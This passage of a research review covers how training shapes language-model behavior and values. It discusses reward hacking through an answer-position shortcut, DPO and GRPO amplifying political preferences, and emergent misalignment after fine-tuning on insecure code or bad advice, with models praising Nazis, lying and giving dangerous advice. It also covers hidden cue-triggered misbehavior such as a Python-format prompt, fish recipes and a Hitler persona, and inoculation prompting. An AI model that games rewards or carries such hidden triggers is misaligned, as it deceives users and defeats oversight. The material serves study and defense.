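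Language models can misgeneralize in the same basic way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a counterpart of CoinRun from 1,266 school mathematics problems with four answer options. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, but the correct answer in training was always option A, so a model could earn the same reward by choosing A without solving the problem.

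On test problems with shuffled options, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Unlike a maze agent with random initial weights, the Llama and Qwen models could already do much of the task. This ability might protect a model from relying on the shortcut, but it wasn't enough to protect Llama. The training schedule may have favored the shortcut, since in its first stage the models answered with a single letter and had no room to calculate.

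Like the CoinRun agent, some models stayed capable but did not pursue the intended goal. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned its way to the correct solution and then chose a wrong option on 66% of the test problems, as judged by a language model. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning.

The preference for option A also persisted in some runs after Mishra and colleagues trained the models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. Several recovered, but two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of 50 general-knowledge questions. Before this retraining, the same model had chosen a harmful action over honest work in 84% of samples when the harmful action was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who tested only the first arrangement might have concluded that the model had acquired a harmful value.

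The maze thresholds are much less likely to carry over. A distinguishing example in supervised fine-tuning contains the right answer, but in reinforcement learning the model must find a better action itself. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in small language models trained from scratch on a puzzle, using reinforcement learning that compared groups of attempts at the same problem. The model could learn a rarely used action from a group only if at least one attempt in it used the action and succeeded. Near the boundary, a run learned the action either for every rule of the puzzle or for none, and the expected number of such groups predicted which outcome occurred.

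The number of useful problems may therefore be much smaller than α suggests. Suppose 1% of problems distinguish the goal from its proxy, and the model solves these in the intended way on 2% of attempts. If the model attempts each problem eight times, it will solve about 15% of the distinguishing problems in the intended way at least once, or 0.15% of all problems. A model that is better at the intended behavior before training could learn it from far fewer distinguishing problems.

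Regret-based selection is appealing for language models because it doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance. But it needs an estimate of the best achievable reward on each task, and this estimate already failed in a maze with ten keys and three chests. It also needs correct rewards on the tasks where the intended goal and the proxy diverge. If a grader makes mistakes on those tasks, selecting them more often would strengthen the wrong behavior, and a model might learn to rely on what the grader rewards.

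Latent policy gradients face a different obstacle. Brown and Young knew every goal their agents had trained on, could describe each by a color and a shape, and had hundreds of agents from which to fit 57 numbers. They present the method as groundwork for studying the values of frontier models. Applying it to a frontier model would first require a list of properties that describe the model's training goals, as color and shape did for the agents, and a way to represent what pre-training had already taught the model to favor.

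## Values in language models: varying the share of each side's opinions

Surveys record which answers each group of people prefers on political and social questions, so researchers can set how often each group's opinions appear in training and then check whose answers the model gives. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, which comes closest to repeating the frequency experiments with values.

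### The design

The questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Liu and colleagues compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained on half of each set and held out the other half.

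They expanded each training question into 25 reworded versions, which gave 2,500 examples for party. The *mixture* is the share of examples that favor the first group's answer. It ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, while the prompts and the number of examples stayed the same. Its exact role depends on the training method:

- In SFT, it is the share of examples whose target is the first group's answer.
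- In DPO, every pair contains both groups' answers, and the mixture is how often the first group's answer is the preferred one.
- *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each prompt several times, here eight. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For each prompt, the researchers drew one side's answer at random as the one to reward, and the mixture was the first group's chance of being drawn.

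They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families) in five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in either order. Every stage before the last used a 50% mixture, so most models started the last stage without a strong preference.

Each side's share of the training mixture is both the frequency of its opinions and the reliability of the rule that predicts them. If Democrats' opinions make up 70% of the mixture, the rule "answer as most Democrats do" is right on 70% of the training examples.

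### Agreement and amplification

If a model gives the first group's most common answer to *n*₁ questions and the second group's to *n*₂, then

agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

*Amplification* is how far agreement goes beyond the mixture *p*. It equals agreement − *p* when *p* is above 0.5, and *p* − agreement when *p* is below 0.5.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 70% of the examples favor the Democrats' answers. The trained model gives the Democrats' answer to 81 of 100 questions, the Republicans' to 9, and some other answer to 10. Agreement is 81/90 = 0.9, and amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

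The table shows amplification in points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding 50%. A model that always agreed with the more common opinion would score +25. A model whose agreement equaled the mixture would score 0, and one that didn't respond to the mixture would score −25.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
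|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 |

On covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and sequence. On new questions, agreement also followed the mixture, but less strongly. Most of the change came between mixtures of 30% and 70%, and the curve leveled off outside that range. The effect on new questions also depended on the topic. After SFT, party scores averaged about 0, while education scores were between −9 and −13.

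Liu and colleagues also diluted the party examples with up to five times as many general-knowledge questions. When Democrats' answers made up 70% of the party examples, the largest dilution reduced them to about 12% of the training set, but they still outnumbered Republicans' answers by seven to three. Amplification fell slightly with the first batch of added questions and showed no consistent further decline. This matches the backdoor experiments, where unrelated data offered little protection.

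The amount of feedback can matter even when each side's share of it is fixed. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained two copies of a small Qwen model on simulated preferences, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The copies gave different answers to 20.6% of new questions with 10 simulated users per question, and to 32.9% with 50. Replacing both audiences with the general population reduced the disagreement to 3.8%. Each condition was run only once.

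### How much amplification comes from the scoring

Agreement counts only the model's most probable answer, so a model that learned the training proportions exactly can appear to amplify them. In a 60% mixture, if the two sides' answers are spread at random over the reworded versions, the Democrats' answer appears in about 15 of the 25 versions of a typical question. A model that learned this proportion exactly would give that answer a probability of 60%, making it the top answer. The Republicans' answer would be more common for some questions by chance, so agreement would be about 0.85. One Llama model trained with SFT on this mixture scored 0.72. Over all eight mixtures, exact learning would give an average amplification of about 21 points, more than the 15 measured for SFT.

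Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification was lower for every sequence, with the largest drop for SFT, but it remained positive. A positive value doesn't prove that the model exaggerates its training mixture, because the new score compares the model with the two groups' real answer distributions, which are often close together. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans agree with a statement. A model that faithfully reproduces a 60% mixture agrees 60% of the time, which is 5 points from the Democrats and 15 from the Republicans, and the groups are 10 points apart. The score is then 0.5 + (15 − 5)/(2 × 10) = 1, the highest possible agreement with Democrats.

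With DPO, amplification follows from the objective itself. If training runs to its optimum, the odds of the first group's answer become

final odds = starting odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1, so the ratio is raised to the tenth power. A 60% mixture multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, which takes an undecided model to a probability of 98%. An earlier study, *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), found a related pattern in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. DPO strengthened the models' preference for majority answers, while their fit to minority preferences was poor from the start and got worse.

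Under GRPO, too, a model earns the most reward by always giving the more common answer, yet the two sequences that ended with GRPO amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learns nothing from a prompt when all eight of its answers get the same reward. After DPO, the models were already very confident even when the mixture was balanced, so the eight answers would often have been identical.

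Amplification also largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and agreement on covered questions stayed close to the proportions in the training mixture. For SFT and DPO, another language model had written each example's reasoning to justify the answer already assigned. A model trained on such text argues for one side from the start rather than weighing both, and small details of the question may determine which side. Its final answers could then vary from question to question roughly as the training examples did.

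### Undoing a preference

To see whether further training can remove a preference, Liu and colleagues first used SFT to give Llama different party preferences, then trained it again on each of the eleven mixtures. The table shows the share of opposing opinions that brought agreement to between 0.4 and 0.6 for the two most extreme starting points.

| Second stage | Starting from agreement with Republicans only | Starting from 98% agreement with Democrats |
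|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 70% | between 60% and 70% |
| GRPO | not reached even at 100% | 80% or more |

The DPO formula explains the DPO row. A balanced mixture multiplies the starting odds by 1, so the model's original preference doesn't change. If the model initially gives its preferred answer a probability of 99%, bringing it to even odds takes 61% opposing data, or 72% if that probability is 99.99%.

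GRPO fails for the same reason reinforcement learning failed in the puzzle experiment. A model that always gives the Republican answer never produces a Democratic one that training could reward.

Sequences that combined DPO and GRPO kept the most of the original preference. With SFT, DPO and then GRPO, no final mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 Llama starting points, 5 of the Qwen ones and 8 of the OLMo ones. The middle stage in these runs used the same mixture as the first, which gave the preference more time to become established. This sequence had amplified preferences the least when it started from a balanced model, so low amplification doesn't mean a preference is easy to correct.

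SFT also had a learning rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, so its ability to overwrite a preference may come partly from larger updates.

Two models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily a prompt sways them. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard the question and pick the opposing group's answer. This instruction changed 58% of the targeted answers in models that had been neutral after both stages, but only 5% to 7% in models that had started with a clear preference and then become neutral. These figures come from only nine models, but a clear first preference made models harder to sway with prompts in all three model families.

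### Why ordinary preference data change values so little

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked models' values during training on commonly used data. They asked Llama and Qwen models 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

SFT changed the models' positions quickly. WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on immigration 38 points more neutral, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, made them 15 points more supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions, but each change matched the most common position in the data. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral, many of them refusals, and 67% in Alpaca were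 supportive. A later section covers attempts to predict such changes in advance.

Further training on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, had much less effect. DPO changed no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics that Bhatia and colleagues tabulate. But another method raised support for climate action by 27 points, so their description of the changes as minimal is a little strong.

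They attribute this to a small *value gap*, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took nearly the same position and differed mainly in style. To test this, they built 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed answer. DPO raised the Llama model's support for abortion by 84 points when they marked the supportive answers as preferred, and raised its opposition by 90 points when they marked the opposed answers as preferred.

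The ordinary datasets contain opinions, but those opinions are not reliable cues to which answer people preferred. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers about immigration, and all 2,000 answers are supportive. Because support appears in every answer, it gives no information about which one people preferred. Replacing the rejected answers with opposed ones halves the number of supportive answers, but support then identifies the preferred answer in every pair.

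A model can also keep its existing preferences when the two answers differ. In Liu and colleagues' DPO data, the answers in every pair took different sides, but with a balanced mixture each side was preferred half the time, and the models' preferences didn't change. Bhatia and colleagues measured how much the answers differed in the ordinary datasets, but not which side people preferred when the answers differed.

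Even with a wide value gap, PPO, which penalizes departures from the starting model, barely changed the WildChat-trained Llama model's stances. It had a larger effect on models trained on Alpaca, raising their opposition by 16 to 54 points, depending on the topic, when opposed answers were preferred. However, the paper prints identical changes for Llama and Qwen in this condition, so one set is presumably a copying error.

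### A value or an answer pattern

A model can match a group's survey answers without having learned anything about the group's opinions. Liu and colleagues trained their models to answer with an option's number, and always listed the options in the same order. When they reversed that order on covered questions, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too. The models were therefore often repeating the number they had learned for a question, even though it now stood for the opposite opinion. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, especially in models trained with DPO or GRPO.

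The held-back questions are a better test, since the models had no number to remember for them. But a habit of choosing high-numbered answers could still carry over. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the evangelicals' most common answer had a higher number than the other group's. If the held-back questions were similar, a model that had learned only this habit would agree with evangelicals about two thirds of the time. On the held-back religion questions, the models' agreement was about 20 points away from an even split on average, so the habit could explain much of the shift. It would also produce a curve that levels off, because a model that already picks the higher number every time can't shift any further.

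The same doubt applies to the transfer of preferences between models. Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences and had them answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic. The researchers then trained smaller "student" models on the answers, none of which concerned opinions. On the covered survey questions, the agreement scores of the paired teachers differed by 62.8 points on average, and those of their students by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The students' gap was small but had the same direction for every training sequence, group pair, student model and source of questions.

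Some of this could be a transferred preference for certain numbers. On the common-sense questions, which had numbered options, paired teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they answered "1". However, students also picked up preferences from lettered answers and from written solutions to arithmetic problems, where a habit of choosing certain numbers is a much less likely explanation.

Other experiments give better evidence that training can change more than an answer pattern. Törnberg and colleagues removed whole policy areas from the training data and tested larger models on those areas. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the political gap between the two copies was at least about two thirds as large as when the training data covered all areas. For Mistral-7B, the gap carried over consistently only to economic and welfare questions, and for GPT-OSS-20B, its direction varied with the topic and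 the prompt. The next section covers a more extreme form of generalization, in which training on bad advice in a narrow area changes how a model behaves in general.

Multiple-choice tests can also pick up habits such as a tendency to agree, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests political bias with open-ended answers as well. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) controlled for both problems in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They trained models from the GPT, Llama and Gemma families towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, using everyday decisions with two options. They tested the models with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a preference for the first or second option would cancel out. Models trained with SFT chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. The shift was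 similarly strong for work and family decisions, which the training data left out, and it also appeared when the models answered in their own words.

Although these models were fine-tuned only on multiple-choice questions, they learned something general enough to count as a value in the sense used here. But their multiple-choice and free answers didn't change at the same rate. When instructed to take the opposing side, some partly trained models no longer chose its option but could still argue for it in their own words. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how far a value has changed. The SFT data in this study were entirely one-sided, so the results don't show whether a 60% or 70% share of one side's opinions would shift free answers as sharply as it shifted the choice of a number.

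## Bad advice in the fine-tuning mix: when a share of the data changes general conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests, all answered with insecure code and no warning. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the training data. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have since also produced it with bad advice on health, law, finance and other subjects. Most studies count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

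The training data fit the rule "give bad answers to this kind of request", but they fit "be a bad assistant" equally well. A question on another subject is the conflict test. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, identify a rule between these two by dividing a prompt into the situation that the user describes and the request itself. Suppose a user mentions a dispute with a landlord and then asks for dinner ideas. A model trained on bad legal advice might give a harmful answer because the situation resembles its training data, although nobody asked for legal advice. Which rules survive depends on what else is in the training set:

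| Training data | Always misbehave | Misbehave when legal matters come up | Give bad answers to legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad legal advice only | fits | fits | fits |
| The same, plus good answers to unrelated prompts | contradicted | fits | fits |
| The same, plus good answers to unrelated requests that mention a legal situation | contradicted | contradicted | fits |

Models trained only on bad advice often learn the broadest rule. To find out why, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million components and found the ones that became more active after training on bad answers. One of these components normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting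 it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed the misbehavior.

One proposed explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters. Strengthening a bad character reduces the training error because it makes all the bad answers in the training set more likely at once, but it also strengthens that character's other habits. In this report's terms, the bad character is a highly available way to fit the data.

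### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues wanted to find out how much of a dataset someone would have to check, so they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) used the same model and number of examples in four fields. Other researchers diluted bad examples with ordinary conversations instead.

| Study | Bad examples | Rest of the data | Misalignment on ordinary questions |
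|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | insecure code | secure code | mild at 75% bad |
| Wang and colleagues | subtly wrong health advice | correct health advice | appears at 25% bad |
| Ouyang and colleagues | wrong code | correct code | no effect at any mixture tested |
| Ouyang and colleagues | wrong financial, health or legal advice | correct advice in the same field | noticeable only above 75% bad |
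| Dubiński and colleagues | insecure code | general chat | below 0.4% of answers, even at 90% bad |

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* concludes that 10% incorrect data is enough for a dramatic drop in both performance and safety. The results in the table contradict the safety claim, and the paper's abstract reports damage only to domain performance at low shares of incorrect data. The point for 100% correct data is also GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so a small difference at 90% correct could come from fine-tuning itself.

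Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Ouyang and colleagues had each model give its most probable answer, which can hide a misaligned answer that the model would give one time in five. Wang and colleagues sampled answers but used a stricter definition of misalignment, counting only malicious, illegal or unethical suggestions. The choice of questions matters too. In the original experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

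The "share of bad data" also means different things in these studies. When good and bad health advice answer the same kind of question, nothing in the prompt separates them, so the share is the reliability of the rule "health questions call for bad answers". When insecure code is mixed with general chat, the subject separates good from bad perfectly. Changing the share then changes only how frequent the bad examples are, because the rule "misbehave when code comes up" always holds.

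Dubiński and colleagues tested that narrower rule by asking the same ordinary questions with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. With this prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when 20% of its training data was insecure code, and 25.0% of the time when 90% was. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 31.2% to 43.3%. Some misalignment appeared with only 5% insecure code. Diluting the insecure code had hidden the misalignment from the standard test, and raising its share from 20% to 90% made little difference to GPT-4o. This resembles the backdoor experiments, where clean data without the trigger offered little protection.

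The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, recipes contained poison if and only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

Dilution doesn't always work even on the standard test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that misalignment persisted when unrelated chat was mixed with bad financial, medical and sports advice, and that the subject of the advice affected misalignment far more than the mixing did. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement about dilution to the length of the test prompts. The standard questions are very short, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment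 in Qwen models of two sizes.

### Retraining on good data

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a model that insecure code had already misaligned. After 35 training steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned when the new data was secure code, and 0.5% when it was correct health advice. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so good data from another field mostly suppressed the broad misbehavior but left more of that habit in place.

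Dubiński and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its misalignment fell close to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the Python prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so some misalignment remained, but far less than the 22% that remained when good and bad data were mixed. The difference is plausibly because a mixture keeps supplying bad examples until the end of training.

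How quickly models recover is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between misaligning and realigning data, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Perhaps a model can learn from a few examples to write longer or shorter answers, and this may change its score before its conduct has changed much.

### Differences between models and between training runs

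Even data that are entirely bad don't always cause the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code. They compared each with a copy trained on secure code to cancel out the general effects of fine-tuning. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than their copies in both training runs, and three others were significantly more misaligned in one run. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models (its correlation with size was 0.67).

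The count is low partly because the training data was insecure code. In Mai and Kaczér's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 5.3% of the time after training on insecure code, but 34% to 38% of the time after training on bad security, legal or medical advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals during training and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. By then the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. The other two would have kept 75% and 87%. But a developer needs a good test to know when to stop, because under adversarial prompts the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

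How much a model learns from its data seems to affect misalignment more than the learning-rate schedule does. In most of the runs by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment rose as training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, looking for one that fit the data equally well with less misalignment, but the differences were small. Early stopping could still reduce misalignment if loss keeps falling after the model has mostly learned the task.

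Zhang and colleagues also predicted which questions would bring out misalignment, using the activations each question produced before fine-tuning. These activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a simpler predictor, the distance between a test prompt and the average training prompt in the original model's activations. They tested 822 prompts in 12 combinations of model and dataset. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more "evil" a judge found the trained model's answer. The average rank correlation between distance and "evil" ratings was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These correlations are for groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer of each model, so they overstate how well distance predicts a single answer.

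The form of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. In both cases the code version produced less misalignment, on average about half as much as the advice version. The direction of change inside the model also differed between code and advice, so Li and colleagues doubt that all such models share one general direction of misalignment. Wang and colleagues likewise found that insecure code gave the most unusual pattern of misbehavior, though the same "toxic" component was active in all their misaligned models. Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model switches entirely to an evil character. When they prompted a model to play such a character, how evil its answers were was unrelated to how far the question was from the training data. Perhaps fine-tuning strengthens a bad character mainly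 in contexts that resemble the training data.

The percentage of bad examples therefore predicts little on its own. In one study, GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of its fine-tuning data was subtly wrong health advice, but not when the same share was insecure code. Diluted insecure code misaligned it only in certain contexts.

### A fixed context as a perfectly reliable cue

In the mixtures above, good examples showed the model where not to misbehave. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, removed them. He trained three models only on bad medical advice, with an instruction in every prompt to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to ordinary questions:

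| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Training on the same advice without tags had produced rates between 9.5% and 23.5%. Adding an equal proportion of good medical data hardly changed the contrast. A reworded instruction still produced about half the effect in the Qwen model, so the model had learned to respond to more than the exact wording.

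A model can learn to depend on an instruction that is present in every training example, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the log-odds of a bad answer are *b* + *wx*, where *b* is a general tendency and *x* is the strength of the instruction in the model's activations. If *x* is always 3 in training, each gradient step changes *w* three times as much as *b*, and *w* is multiplied by 3 again when computing the log-odds. The instruction therefore accounts for nine tenths of the total increase. If the log-odds start at −6 and rise by 5, the probability of a bad answer is 27% with the instruction and 0.4% without it. Training doesn't correct this split because no example lacks the instruction.

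The tags were less effective at containing the effect of financial advice. Models trained on tagged financial advice still gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time when the tags were absent. Saxena suggests that financial ideas such as risk and return occur in so much general knowledge that the model can't easily separate them from the rest.

The remedy for a reliable cue is a counterexample, and Mai and Kaczér found a cheap way to make some. They took 5,400 examples of bad advice and added 1,080 ordinary requests with good answers. In half of these they inserted a sentence about the user's situation, copied from a random prompt in the bad data, and left the good answer unchanged. They tested the model on broad questions that followed a sentence about a similar situation. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

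| Added good examples | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with a situation from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a situation from the bad data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The model still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when asked for advice in the field it had trained on, so it had kept the narrow rule and mostly dropped the rule about situations. Most of the improvement came from sentences taken from everyday chat, so the cue seems to have been partly the form of the prompt (a personal remark before a request) and only partly its subject. The method also worked when bad advice made up only 10% of the original data, reducing misalignment from 7.5–18.3% to 2.0–4.1%. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the method can't counter a cue that never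 appears in the prompts it copies from.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also use a fixed context on purpose. *Inoculation prompting*, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe, works as follows:

1. Choose a trait in the training data that the model should not learn.
2. Add a system prompt to the training examples that asks for this trait.
3. Fine-tune as usual, then use the model without that prompt.

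In the simplest test of inoculation, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English afterwards. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task. Inoculation names the trait to avoid, unlike the contests between text features, where naming the intended cue steered models towards it.

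Tan and colleagues think this works because the prompt makes the trait unsurprising. As in gradient starvation, an answer that is already likely adds little to the gradient. If the prompt raises a bad answer's probability from 1% to 80%, its weight in the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.20, which puts much less pressure on the model to change in general. Neither a meaningless string nor a similar prompt that didn't mention a flaw in the code reduced misalignment from insecure code. They also taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, though a matching test with "Alice" and capital letters was less successful.

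Another possible explanation is that the model learns the trait fully but shows it only when something like the training prompt is present. A test without the prompt can't distinguish this from not learning the trait. Researchers who made this argument in 2026 repeated several inoculation experiments on small models. With insecure code, one irrelevant fixed prompt also reduced emergent misalignment significantly, and using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt removed its benefit. Switching from one neutral system prompt in training to another in testing was enough to lower the measured misalignment. Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed traits that the researchers wanted to keep. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they still believe that true inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds.

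Later tests confirm that the trait often remains. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. That prompt is an explicit instruction to be malicious, so Dubiński and colleagues' results with innocent prompts are stronger evidence. Their inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model didn't.

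A more extreme case involves a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question has a certain format. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time in that format. Models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when given that prompt again. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many runs. Far fewer prompts triggered the persona in models trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt.

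The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to whether it will act as a trigger. Kwon and colleagues compared the activations each test prompt produced with the average activations from the inoculated training examples. In the smaller model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), experimenters tied the unwanted behavior to a made-up "quarantine" token, but after the model had trained on risky advice, related prompts brought out the behavior without the token.

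The dependence is weaker when the training answers are close to what the model would write anyway. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When later given the same prompt with other questions, the model misbehaved 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on a model's own answers and including written reasoning both resemble Anthropic's reinforcement learning, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in tests without the training prompt.

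### Sports teams and politics

If training strengthens whatever pre-training has associated with the examples, training a model on harmless preferences might also strengthen the opinions associated with them. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested this on Qwen2.5-32B. He trained one copy on 99 examples in which the assistant's favorite team came from the American South, and another on 98 in which it came from a coastal state. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, and preregistered nine political questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 9.

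Both models changed considerably and in much the same way, but neither moved clearly to the left or right. Both expressed more support than the original model for gun rights, usually a conservative position, and for abortion, usually a liberal one. Both also sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always answered 9.

Since the two datasets differed in region and the models hardly differed in their answers, region can't explain most of the change. Both datasets repeated the same question about a hundred times, with a short answer that stated a preference. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model normally avoided. They may also have become less coherent, since they often contradicted themselves when asked to explain a rating. With one run per dataset and only nine questions, a small regional effect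 could have gone unnoticed. But the second model was an essential control, because someone who had trained only the Southern one could have taken its answers on guns and gay marriage as proof that it had picked up the region's politics.

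## Predicting a model's change in values from its real training data

Terry's forecast about sports teams and politics failed even with two small, simple datasets. Forecasting is harder for developers, because their data cover thousands of topics and haven't been balanced for an experiment. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study published in July 2026, tests whether researchers can use such data to forecast changes in a model's values before training it. The researchers worked mostly with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, because its developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training.

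### Ranking 265 values

The 43,960 queries come from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. Each query forces an implicit choice between two values, such as playfulness and sensitivity about mental health. The original set has 3,307 narrow values, which the Olmo study grouped into 265. A judge model compares each answer with 14 sample answers, which range from strongly opposed (0) to strongly in favor (6) for each value. The answer counts as favoring the value on which it is placed higher.

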